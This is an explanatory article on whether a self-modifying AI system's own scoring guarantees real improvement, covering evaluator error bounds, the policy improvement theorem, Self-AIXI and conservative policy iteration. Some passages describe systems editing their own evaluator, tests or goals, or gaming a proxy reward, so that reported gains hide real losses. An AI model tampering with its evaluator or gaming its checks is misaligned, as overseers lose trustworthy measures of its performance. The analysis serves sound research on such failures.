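# Whether self-evaluated improvement guarantees progress in self-modifying AI systems

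## How a system can judge and change itself

A self-modifying AI system is a program that makes lasting changes to itself. It may change its policy (the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation), its code, the numerical weights of a neural network, the evaluator it uses to score its own work, or its goals. Many such systems also score each proposed change themselves and keep the ones that score better. This selection alone tends to raise the score from round to round. Whether the system itself gets better depends on how closely the score follows what people want from the system.

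Self-modification requires lasting changes to the system. A chatbot that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake improves the draft but not itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts an agent as self-evolving only if its changes persist from one session to the next and some signal, such as a number, a written critique or an outcome, steers them toward better performance.

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Jürgen Schmidhuber later designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Working systems now do parts of this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74 percent of them from 2026.

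### The loop

Azure SQL Database, a cloud database, runs a simple version of this process. Microsoft says its automatic tuning feature can create an index (a lookup structure that saves the database from reading a whole table), drop an index, or return to an earlier way of running a query that worked better. After each change, it checks whether performance has improved, and it undoes the change if it finds a loss or no significant gain. According to Microsoft, the monitoring is continuous, so the next adjustment starts from the retuned database.

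The same four steps recur in far more ambitious systems:

1. A **proposer** generates a candidate change.
2. An **evaluator** scores the changed system, and usually the current one as well.
3. A **gate** accepts or rejects the change, usually by comparing the two scores.
4. The system that comes out of the gate runs the next round.

In the database, the fourth step has a limited effect. A new index changes how fast queries run but doesn't change the tuning feature, so the same code makes the next proposal. When an agent edits its own code, however, the edited code may write the next edit.

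The evaluator's output is the **estimated score**. The **true score**, written J, is how well the system does by the standard that matters. For the database, J might be its speed for all users over the coming year, and the estimated score its speed over a few days of measurement. If those days are quiet, a useless index can look good. Chen and colleagues count anything that maps a candidate to a signal of quality as an evaluator, including formal proof checkers, test suites, human raters and language models acting as judges. These evaluators differ enormously in how far their estimates can be from J.

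*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines J as an AI agent's expected reward, between 0 and 1, over the whole range of tasks that users bring. The paper's agents keep the language model fixed and edit the harness, which is the prompts, tools and code around the model. Because the edits respond to failures, an evaluator may score them only on the failed tasks, and so can miss tasks that the edits break. For example, if an agent fails 20 tasks out of 100 and an edit repairs 8 of those but breaks 10 that used to work, this evaluator records a gain of 8 tasks, while J has fallen by 2 tasks in 100.

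*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) makes the same distinction in different terms. It separates a learner's risk, its expected error on data from the environment it operates in, from its utility, the internal quantity that triggers a self-modification. Utility may depend on test results, speed or memory use, and the paper does not assume that raising utility lowers risk.

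### States, rewards and values

Much of the theory of guaranteed improvement comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Sutton and Barto set out the vocabulary in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

At each time step an agent observes a **state**, a description of its situation, and picks an **action**. One step later it enters a new state and receives a **reward**, which is a single number. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A **policy**, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

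The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. A sum over an endless future can be infinite, so the usual approach shrinks later rewards by a **discount factor** γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent with γ near 0 values mainly immediate rewards, and it gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1.

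Two **value functions** give the expected total discounted reward. V(s) is the expected total for an agent that starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected total for an agent that starts in s, takes action a first, whether or not the policy would choose it, and then follows the policy. Both functions depend on the policy.

One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Each can is worth 1, and letting the battery run flat costs 3, because someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it. To put numbers on the rest, suppose that waiting brings in one can per step, that searching brings in three, and that a search on a low battery ends with a flat battery half the time. Under the policy "always wait",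 with γ = 0.9, both states have V = 10. Now let the robot search once and then go back to waiting:

- On a high battery, Q = 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12.
- On a low battery, the immediate reward averages 3 and −3, which is 0, so Q = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Searching once and then following the current policy is better than following that policy throughout when the battery is high, but worse when it is low. By comparing the value of the first option (Q) with that of the second (V), a system can judge a change of behaviour before committing to it.

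The robot does not know these values at first and has to estimate them, for instance by averaging the returns that followed each state and action in the past. The estimated value function is then the evaluator, and changing the policy to favour high-scoring actions is the self-modification. If the rewards capture what matters, J for a policy is V averaged over the robot's possible starting states.

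Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even at the cost of losing the game. Its value estimates could predict that reward perfectly and still be a poor measure of its chances of winning.

### How much error a gate can tolerate

An evaluator does not have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose its report is never off by more than e, in either direction, on the old system or the new one. Write Ĵ for the estimated score. The true score of the new system is then at least Ĵ(new) − e, and that of the old system at most Ĵ(old) + e. Subtracting the second from the first gives

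J(new) − J(old) ≥ [Ĵ(new) − Ĵ(old)] − 2e.

If the evaluator's estimate of each system's performance is off by at most e, an estimated gain above 2e guarantees a real gain. The threshold is 2e because the evaluator could overrate the new system by e and underrate the old one by e.

If an old system scores 50 and a new one scores 53, the estimated gain is 3 points. If each score can be off by at most e = 1 point, the true scores are at worst 51 and 52, which is still a gain of 1. If e = 2, the true scores could be 52 and 51, and the change would pass the gate despite a loss of 1. The true gain could also be as large as 7, since the errors could run the other way. The inequality gives only the worst case. For example, an evaluator that overrates every version by exactly 2 points measures every gain correctly, because the two errors cancel.

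Cai and colleagues prove this inequality for the case where the agent's reward differs by at most a fixed amount from what its designer would ideally want. This is a strong assumption because the bound has to hold for every version of the agent, including versions that the process itself generated and selected. A test suite does not come with a known value of e, and a bound checked on ordinary programs may fail on a program that was selected because it scored well on that suite.

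If e is known, a gate that requires an estimated gain above 2e is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a change that is not an improvement. Wang and colleagues build a similar safety margin into their gate, which requires a minimum gain on separate validation data and also caps the learner's complexity. A gate with such a margin is not *complete*, meaning that it will reject some real improvements. With e = 1, a change worth one true point can show up as anything from a loss of 1 to a gain of 3, so a gate that requires more than 2 will often reject it.

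Cai and colleagues found a case of this in an experiment on data-science programming problems. Of 288 attempts to modify the harness, two passed validation. One rejected change had an estimated contribution on failed tasks of 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but the lower end of its error range was 0.038, so the gate, working as designed, rejected it. Fresh runs on a separate set of tasks later showed, with 95 percent confidence, an overall gain of at least 0.056 on that set.

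### One change, a sequence of changes, and the pace

People who say that a system "improves itself" may mean that one accepted change was an improvement, that successive changes keep improving the system, or that the improvements are speeding up. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Cai and colleagues separate the first two with an example in which an agent solves one of four equally common tasks. Its first self-modification makes it solve a second task, so J rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the evaluator, which is exact here, confirms the gain. In one version, the next modification makes it solve a third task, while in the other, no later modification changes performance. The two versions are identical up to and including the first success, so no measurement of that first round can distinguish them.

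A system can keep improving without improving faster. If it gains 8 points, then 4, then 2, and each later gain is half the one before, it improves every time but its total gain never reaches 16 points. For the pace to rise, the changes must also make the system better at finding further changes, which is what *recursive self-improvement* properly means. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a second survey titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, not yet peer reviewed, argue that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive self-improvement. They conclude that existing studies show some systems getting better at producing updates in limited settings, but no reliable acceleration.

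A self-modifying agent's best score can rise over a series of edits even when the average edit has little effect. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) examined 39 edits by the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the edits changed the score by an average of 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The best score in the run reached 50 percent, but simulated runs with small average effects gave a median best score of 51 percent, so selection among widely varying results could explain the rise. In a comparison run without the archive, each working version replaced its parent whatever its score, and the best result in 80 rounds was 23.3 percent, up from 20 at the start. Luck probably also contributed to the 50 percent score, because the experiment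 evaluated each agent only once.

As long as the evaluator stays the same, the 2e inequality also applies directly to the first and last versions in a sequence, so the error in the total estimated gain is at most 2e, however many rounds lie between them. With e = 2, an estimated gain of 1 point in a single round doesn't guarantee that the system improved in that round. But ten such rounds add up to an estimated gain of 10 points, of which at least 6 are real.

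### What the system may change

This last result depends on the evaluator staying the same. Suppose each round uses a new evaluator, still accurate to within 2 points, and shows an estimated gain of 3. Each evaluator can underrate the current system by 2 and overrate its successor by 2, so the system can actually lose 1 point per round. After ten rounds, the reported gains total 30 points, but the system may be 10 points worse. With a single fixed evaluator and the same error, a reported gain of 30 would guarantee a true gain of at least 26.

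Whether the system may change its own evaluator therefore matters a great deal. Changes to the policy, code or weights can all go wrong, but a fixed evaluator at least measures them by the same standard. Changes to the goals also mean that the old and new systems no longer aim at the same thing, so the gate that accepts or rejects changes can compare them only if it keeps one standard.

Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent by definition, because it specifies the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Builders of self-modifying systems have to enforce that boundary themselves, and they draw it in different places. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which uses programs called HyperAgents, a "meta agent" can rewrite both itself and the part that solves tasks, but the evaluation procedure and the rule for choosing which version to build on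 stay fixed. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the prompt for each self-modification includes an instruction to leave tests and evaluation infrastructure alone, which protects the evaluator only if the agent follows it or something else in the system enforces it.

Wang and colleagues allow a learner to modify more of itself: its update rules, the range of functions it can represent, its architecture, the computing machinery it runs on, and even the component that selects and approves modifications. Chen and colleagues divide the work in their survey mainly by the type of evaluator. They reserve the term "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, and nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall into this category. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, and there is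 no fixed, external evaluator.

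## When improvement is guaranteed: exact values and the policy improvement theorem

If an evaluator makes no errors, any gain it reports is real. But it still has to score the changed system, and for an agent that acts over a long future, this means working out the consequences of every later decision. The policy improvement theorem of reinforcement learning removes that requirement by showing that the exact values of the current policy are enough to find a new policy that is at least as good in every state, without first running or scoring it.

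Howard (1960) based a method called policy iteration on this idea in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. Blackwell, a mathematician who worked on the same kind of decision problem, credited Howard with solving it. Richard Bellman had published similar work in 1957, but Howard (2002) recalled not knowing of it while writing the thesis that led to the method.

### The theorem and its proof

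Let π be the current policy, with value functions V_π and Q_π, and let π′ be a proposed new policy. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, states the theorem for policies that always choose the same action in the same state:

If Q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s, then V_π′(s) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s.

If the first inequality is strict in some state, the second is strict there too. The theorem also holds for policies that choose actions at random.

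Suppose a problem has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. In A, staying gives a reward of 1 per step, while moving to B gives 0. In B, staying gives 2 per step. An agent that always stays has V(A) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and V(B) = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Moving from A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is more than 10, so the agent should move instead. This raises V(A) from 10 to 18 and leaves V(B) at 20.

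Here the new value of A equals the Q-value used to choose the switch, because the agent leaves A and never returns. In general, the Q-value is only a lower bound on the new value. The can-collecting robot had a value of 10 when it always waited, and searching once on a high battery before going back to waiting was worth 12. Suppose half of these searches leave the battery high and half run it down to low. A robot that searches whenever its battery is high, and waits otherwise, then has a value of about 13.6 on a high battery, because it can search again each time the battery stays high.

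The theorem's condition is that departing from the old policy for a single step does not lower value, and its conclusion is that switching permanently does not either. To connect the two, we can consider an agent that follows π′ for the first n steps and π afterwards. When n = 0, its value is V_π(s). When n = 1, its value is Q_π(s, π′(s)), which is at least as high by the condition.

Now let the agent follow π′ for a second step. After the first step it is in some state S₁, where following π would be worth V_π(S₁). Taking one more step under π′ is worth Q_π(S₁, π′(S₁)), and this is again at least as high, because the condition holds in every state. The same argument applies to the third step and to all later ones. With E′ for the expected value when π′ chooses the actions, this gives

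V_π(s) ≤ E′[R₁ + γV_π(S₁)]
≤ E′[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²V_π(S₂)]
≤ …
≤ E′[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …] = V_π′(s).

The old policy's contribution shrinks with each line. With γ = 0.9, its weight is below 0.00003 after 100 steps. In the limit, only the new policy's rewards remain.

Because no state's value falls, J can't fall either, whichever mix of starting states it averages over. An edit that repairs some tasks and breaks others would fail the theorem's condition on the tasks it breaks.

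### Policy iteration

Policy iteration applies the theorem repeatedly. It first computes the exact value of every state under the current policy by solving a set of linear equations, one per state. Then, in each state, it switches to the action with the highest Q-value. The new policy always meets the theorem's condition because the best action in a state is worth at least as much as whatever the old policy did there. The procedure then repeats both steps with the new policy.

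A finite problem has finitely many states and actions, so there are only finitely many ways to assign one action to each state. Each round produces a policy that is better in at least one state and worse in none, so no policy can come up twice and the procedure must end. Actions that tie for best could still make the procedure alternate between equally good policies. To prevent this, *Decision Processes*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, has the procedure keep the old action unless another is strictly better.

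The policy at which it stops is optimal. If no action in any state has a Q-value above the current V, then the actions chosen by any other policy also have Q-values of at most V. The same step-by-step proof, with the inequalities reversed, then shows that no other policy has a higher value in any state.

Policy iteration often takes only a few rounds. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a car rental company can move up to five cars a night between two sites, each of which holds at most 20 cars, so there are 441 possible states. Starting from a policy of never moving any cars, policy iteration reached an optimal policy after four improvements. Poupart (2025), in slides for a course at the University of Waterloo, works through a four-state problem in which the first improvement raises the state values from 0, 0, 10 and 10 to 31.6, 38.6, 44.0 and 54.2, and the next round changes nothing.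 Every change is an improvement, and the changes continue until the policy is optimal, but nothing speeds up the process, because the procedure that finds the improvements is the same in every round.

A test that looks one step ahead can still detect changes that bring benefits only after several steps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem with two actions, "up" and "down", that helps show why. In its simplest version, each "up" gives a modest reward as long as the agent has never gone down. The first "down" gives 0, and each further "down" in a row gives 1. After the agent has gone down once, going up always gives 0.

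Let the modest reward be 0.5 and the discount factor 0.9. The agent is then in one of three states: it has never gone down, it has just gone down, or it went down at some point but has since gone back up. Policy iteration starts from "always up":

| Policy | Never down | Just went down | Back up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first improvement | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| After the second improvement | 9 | 10 | 9 |

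Under "always up", a first "down" is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the agent does not switch in the starting state. It first switches in the state where it has just gone down, which it never visits under "always up". There, a second "down" gives a reward of 1 and "up" gives 0. Switching raises the value of that state to 10. In the next round, a first "down" is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 5, so the agent switches in the other two states as well.

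### When the loop stops short

Computing values for every state, including those the agent never reaches, is rarely practical. *On-Line Policy Iteration for Infinite Horizon Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2021) studies a version of policy iteration that improves the policy only in the states the system encounters as it runs. This version also stops after finitely many stages, but at a policy that is only locally optimal. In the up/down problem, an agent that starts with "always up" and updates only the states it visits never updates its action after a "down", so it stays at a value of 5 when 9 is available.

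The loop can also stop before it reaches the best policy because the agent can represent only some policies. Policy iteration chooses the action in each state separately, but a neural network computes its actions in all states from the same weights, so changing its behaviour in one state may change it in others. Suppose an agent can represent only "always up" and "always down", which are worth 5 and 9 from the start state. If it follows "always up" and requires the theorem's condition to hold before it changes policy, it won't switch. The condition never accepts a worse policy, but here it rejects a better one, because the first "down" is worth 0 under the values of "always up". Full policy iteration reached "always down" through a policy that uses both actions, which this agent cannot represent.

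Dropping the condition to get past such a barrier gives up the guarantee. Suppose the agent in the two-state problem can also move from B back to A, for a reward of 0, and its policy can only be "always stay" or "always move". It might switch to "always move" because moving from A is worth 18. It would then alternate between A and B, earning nothing, and V(A) would fall from 10 to 0. The condition fails in B, where moving is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and staying is worth 20.

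### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires the true values of the current policy. *Dynamic Programming* obtains them from a perfect model of the environment, and Sutton and Barto say that this requirement and the amount of computation needed limit the classical methods' practical use. Values estimated from experience may be wrong, which weakens the guarantee. Even exact values go out of date when the policy changes. Suppose the agent in the two-state problem has already switched to moving, so that V(A) is 18, but its value function still lists 10. A new option in A pays 1.5 per step for staying. Based on the old value, it appears to be worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5, an improvement on 10, but adopting it would cut the real V(A) from 18 to 15. Any self-modification that changes behaviour without re-evaluating the policy creates this risk, and updating a network's weights can change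 behaviour in many states at once.

The reward function must also stay fixed, because the proof uses the same one for both policies. An agent that rewrites its goals breaks this assumption. If it doubles every reward, V(A) rises from 10 to 20 but its behaviour doesn't change.

In a fixed environment, taking the same action in the same state leads to each outcome with the same probability, whichever policy the agent is running. A self-modification can break this condition indirectly. For example, if new code makes the robot think longer before each action, the battery runs down faster, and the probabilities behind the old Q-values no longer apply. Other agents may also respond to the change. If rivals follow an agent into B and cut its reward there from 2 to 0.5, moving from A is worth only 4.5 and the switch is a loss. Meulemans and colleagues argue more broadly that standard reinforcement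 learning wrongly treats the environment as stationary when it contains other learners.

The assumption that the agent observes the full state can fail when the agent changes its own memory or inputs. A coding agent that shortens its notes to save space may no longer be able to tell whether it has already tried a particular repair. It then has to act the same way in both cases, even though they call for different actions. The values it calculated when it could tell them apart don't predict how well its new policy will perform.

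Finally, the change must not affect the evaluator. In policy iteration, no choice of action can affect the procedure that computes the values and compares the actions. A self-modification that edits this procedure can pass the test without meeting the condition the test was supposed to check.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of one-step improvement to an idealised agent that does not know its environment. The agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed and that no computer can run exactly. AIXI considers a very large class of possible environments, typically every one that a computer program could simulate, and weights each by its prior probability and by how well it has predicted events so far. It then searches through all possible futures to find the best course of action for this weighted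 mixture.

Self-AIXI keeps the mixture of environments but replaces the search with a prediction of its own behaviour. It holds a second mixture, over policies, and updates it by observing its own actions. At each step it does the following:

1. For each available action, it estimates the total reward if it takes that action now and then behaves as its self-model predicts.
2. It takes the action with the highest estimate.
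3. It adds the action and the outcome to its history, and updates both mixtures.

The predicted behaviour serves as the old policy, and the maximisation in the second step is the improvement. As the self-model learns from the improved actions, its predictions include them, and the next maximisation starts from a better policy. The agent uses its whole history as the state, so the state omits nothing about the past. But a history never repeats, so the argument that policy iteration must run out of policies no longer applies. The results for Self-AIXI therefore concern long-run behaviour and do not rule out earlier losses.

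Catt and colleagues prove that the gap between the value of Self-AIXI's behaviour and AIXI's shrinks towards zero on average, when both values are measured by the agent's own mixture of environments. Provided the mixture also comes to predict correctly what would happen if the agent acted as AIXI does, the two agents' expected performance in the real environment becomes equal too.

Both results depend on three assumptions. The first is that the true environment is among those the agent considers. The second is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in its self-model, which is circular because that policy depends on the self-model. The third, which the paper calls "sensible off-policy", concerns histories that the agent could enter but usually doesn't. An agent may come close to the best possible value on the histories it generates but fall far short of it after an action it never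 takes. The assumption limits this second shortfall to less than 1/γ times the first, on average. With γ = 0.9, it can be at most about 11 percent larger. Catt and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that Self-AIXI meets this condition apart from some exotic cases.

Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture with the up/down problem, using a prior that makes the agent nearly certain at the start that it will always go up. Self-AIXI then predicts that after one "down" it would return to "up" and earn nothing from then on, so it goes up, and each "up" confirms the prediction. In the simplest version of the problem the prediction is false, because after one "down" the agent would see that another pays 1 immediately and would go down again. It never finds this out because it never goes down. AIXI, which searches through all futures, would go down at once. Since the other two assumptions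 hold here, the counterexample shows that the convergence proof needs the third or a substitute for it. It doesn't show that Self-AIXI usually fails, because the prior was chosen to make the agent fail.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) later addressed the proof's circular requirement by constructing a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI itself. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle randomises some answers to avoid contradictions.

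*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the third assumption by making Self-AIXI act at random some of the time. The paper proves that the modified agent's value eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible value in the true environment. The margin depends on how often the agent acts at random. The agent's own policy and the true environment must still be among those it considers. Random actions help because they give every short detour some chance of happening, so the agent's predictions have to become accurate for detours too. In the simplest up/down problem, one accidental "down" is enough to get the agent out of the trap.

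The random actions permanently reduce the value the agent achieves, so they must be rare if the margin is to be small. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI, a related agent that predicts its own future rewards without a model of the environment, comes within 0.1 of the optimum on a scale where the best conceivable value is 1. With γ = 0.9, their proof requires that AIQI take a random action at most once in 1,000 steps.

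Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of the two agents on five small problems, giving each agent 500 simulated futures per decision. The self-predicting version did clearly better on three of them. In a maze, for example, its average reward over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps was 1.08, compared with −1.0 for the version without a self-model. There was no significant difference on simplified poker or a biased game of rock-paper-scissors. The evidence is thin, with a single run per problem. Both versions also took random actions, at a rate that started at 20 percent and then declined, so the experiments did not test the purely deterministic agent of the original proof.

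## What estimation error does to the guarantee

The policy improvement theorem requires exact values, but an agent that learns from experience has only estimates. Suppose that in the two-state problem the reward in B is really 0.5 per step instead of 2, so V(B) = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, but the agent estimates it at 12. The agent correctly estimates that staying in A is worth 10. It estimates that moving is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so it switches to moving and expects to gain 0.8. The true value of A instead falls from 10 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, a loss of 5.5.

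### The loss from one update

The damage is bounded if every estimated value is within e of the true one. Suppose the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, so only its value estimates are wrong, and it makes a greedy update, switching in every state to the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

A Q-value counts the value of the next state at a discount of γ, so each estimated Q-value is off by at most γe. As in the 2e inequality, the errors on the two options can add up, so the new action can be worth up to 2γe less than the old one and still look better. The new policy might repeat a mistake of this size at every step, and the discounted total of those losses is 2γe + γ × 2γe + …, which gives

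V_π′(s) ≥ V_π(s) − 2γe/(1 − γ).

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) starts from this bound. With γ = 0.9, one update can lower the policy's value by up to 18e.

Losses near this limit can occur. Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and the discount factor is 0.9. From either state, the old action leads to Y with a reward of 1, so both states have a value of 10. A new action leads to X with a reward of 0.83. The agent's value estimates are off by 0.1, at 10.1 for X and 9.9 for Y. It therefore estimates the new action at 0.83 + 0.9 × 10.1 = 9.92 and the old one at 1 + 0.9 × 9.9 = 9.91. The agent switches in both states and receives 0.83 per step from then on, which lowers the value of each state to 8.3. The loss is 1.7, close to the limit of 1.8.

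If an evaluator scores the current and new policies, each as a whole, to within 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2. A greedy update doesn't require evaluating the new policy, but with γ = 0.9 its worst-case loss is nine times as large.

A safety margin restores the gate's guarantee, as it does for whole-system scores, but here the margin is 2γe, or 0.18 in this example. To set it, the agent has to know the largest error in its value estimates, which may occur in a state it has hardly visited.

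### Errors over many rounds

Exact policy iteration reduces the gap between the current policy's value and the best possible value to at most γ times its previous size in each round. Estimation error can add up to 2γe/(1 − γ) back. With γ = 0.9, this means

new gap ≤ 0.9 × old gap + 18e.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* that, after many rounds, the gap is at most about 2γe/(1 − γ)², which is 180e when γ = 0.9.

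With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 10. An error of e = 0.1 gives a bound of 18, which is useless because even the worst policy is within 10 of the best. An error of e = 0.01 gives a bound of 1.8, which rules out bad policies. The bound is informative only when e is below about 0.056, roughly half a percent of the range of values. With γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, but e has to be below about 0.005, which is about a hundred times stricter relative to the range.

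*Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (2024) proves a version of the guarantee for a finite number of rounds, where e is the error in the Q-values themselves. After t rounds, the gap is at most γᵗ times the initial gap, plus 2e/(1 − γ)². If γ = 0.9, the initial gap is 10 and e = 0.01, the bound after 50 rounds is about 0.05 + 2. Almost all of the bound then comes from estimation error, so further rounds barely reduce it.

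These are worst-case figures. In *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2018) reports that the bounds are often conservative in experiments, and that a few rounds usually produce most of the improvement. He also gives a smaller bound, 2γe/(1 − γ), for the case where the process settles on a single policy. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, this bound is 1.8 instead of 18.

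### Policies that go back and forth

Often the process does not settle, and after a few rounds the policies may start to repeat in a cycle, which researchers call policy oscillation. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) contains a small counterexample with two policies, where the values the agent fits to either one make the other look better.

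An invented example shows how this can happen. From state A, an agent can go left, through B and then D, or right, through C and then E. The rewards are −1 in B and 1 in D, so the undiscounted total for going left is 0. The rewards are −4 in C and 1 in E, so the total for going right is −3. The evaluator is too simple to store a separate value for each state, so it uses one value for both B and E and another for both C and D.

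While the agent goes left, it visits B, which is worth 0, and D, which is worth 1. The evaluator fits both exactly. But C shares its number with D, so C also looks worth 1, and the agent switches to going right. Now it visits C, worth −3, and E, worth 1, and the evaluator fits these exactly too. But B shares its number with E, so B looks worth 1, and the agent switches back. It alternates between 0 and −3 forever. Its estimates are always correct for the states it is visiting, so checking them against its own experience would not reveal the problem.

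In another of the paper's examples, the process settles on the worse of two policies. Bertsekas warns that the policies in a cycle are not guaranteed to be good, and that there is often no way to check. He also describes "chattering", in which the evaluator's parameters converge while the policy keeps changing. This can happen when the parameters settle on a boundary where two actions look equally good, so that tiny changes switch the choice between them.

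*Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes oscillation mainly to large policy changes combined with estimation errors and a restricted set of policies. More data may not help if the evaluator cannot represent the true values. In the left/right problem, the agent could collect data forever and still alternate. As a remedy, Bertsekas favours grouping similar states and solving the smaller problem exactly. The policy then converges and the smaller bound applies, though the grouping introduces error.

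### The performance difference lemma

Another remedy is to change the policy only a little at a time. To see why this helps, we need an exact expression for the difference between two policies. The advantage of an action is how much better it is to take that action once, and then return to the old policy, than to follow the old policy throughout:

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s).

Kakade and Langford prove what is now called the performance difference lemma:

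J(π′) − J(π) = E′[A_π(S₀, A₀) + γA_π(S₁, A₁) + γ²A_π(S₂, A₂) + …].

Here E′ is the expected value when the new policy π′ chooses the actions. The total gain is the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the path the new policy takes.

The proof uses the fact that each advantage equals, on average, the reward plus γ times the old policy's value of the next state, minus its value of the current state. When we sum these advantages with discounting, the value of each later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the new policy's discounted rewards, which sum to J(π′), minus the old policy's value at the start, which is J(π).

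The can-collecting robot illustrates the lemma. When its battery is high, a single search has an advantage of 2, and always searching in that state gains 3.6. The battery stays high after half of the searches, so the expected number of searches, with later ones discounted, is 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1.82. Multiplying this by the advantage of 2 gives the gain of 3.6.

The agent can estimate advantages from its experience with the old policy, but it does not know which states the new policy will visit. A change that looks good on average over the old policy's states may therefore lead to states where the new policy does badly. Similar policies visit similar states, and *Safe Policy Iteration* gives this as the reason that methods with small updates can rely on the old policy's values.

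### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, mixes the proposed policy into the old one. At each step the agent follows the proposed policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Let Ā be the average advantage of the proposed policy's actions over the states the old policy visits, and let M be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any single state. Then

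J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [Ā − 2αγM/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

The first term in the brackets is the gain the agent expects if the states it visits do not change. The second is a penalty for the change in states, and it shrinks as α does. Suppose that γ = 0.9, Ā = 1 and M = 2:

| Probability of following the proposed policy (α) | Guaranteed change in J |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.04 |
| 1.75% | +0.08 |
| 3.7% | 0 |
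| 10% | −0.9 |
| 100% | −26 |

A step size of about 1.75 percent gives the largest guaranteed gain. Above 3.7 percent, the policy may still improve, but the formula no longer guarantees it. If the agent doesn't know M and knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, Kakade and Langford's general rule sets the step size α to 0.25 percent and guarantees a gain of 0.0125, on a scale where values go up to 10.

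In the full algorithm, the agent estimates Ā from fresh trials to within a third of a chosen tolerance and stops if the estimate is below two thirds of the tolerance. Every accepted change therefore has a true average advantage of at least a third of the tolerance. With high probability, every update in the run is an improvement, a much stronger result than the long-run bound for greedy updates. If the tolerance is 1 point on the 10-point scale, the proof allows for up to 7,200 rounds before the algorithm stops.

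The method also tolerates errors that would ruin a greedy update. The proposer's estimates need to be accurate on average over the visited states, not in every state. But the agent must be able to restart from states drawn from a distribution the designer chooses, preferably one that covers many states. The guarantee applies to performance from those starting states. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that, in general, an update can't be made to improve performance from the real starting states as well.

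Small steps limit the immediate loss from a wrong estimate but don't correct the estimate. In the two-state problem, moving from A had an estimated advantage of 0.8 but a true advantage of −5.5. If the agent skips the fresh trials and mixes in this move with a probability of 1 percent, the true value of A falls from 10 to about 9.5. This loss is much smaller than 5.5, and because the agent now visits B occasionally, it can find out that B's rewards are low. If it never corrects its estimate, more steps in the same direction will still lower the true value of A to 4.5.

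*A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) notes that conservative policy iteration may fail to improve the policy if the evaluation error is very large. An agent can reduce that error by running more trials from the states it visits, but this takes a lot of resources. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of conservative policy iteration had yet kept its per-step guarantee when an approximate function, such as a neural network, represents the values.

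### Trust regions

Conservative policy iteration also produces awkward policies, since each one is a mixture of all the earlier ones. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound to any stochastic policy, including one computed by a neural network. It replaced the mixing probability with the total variation distance between the old and new policies, which in a given state is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. Going from 50/50 to 60/40 between two actions, for example, is a distance of 0.1.

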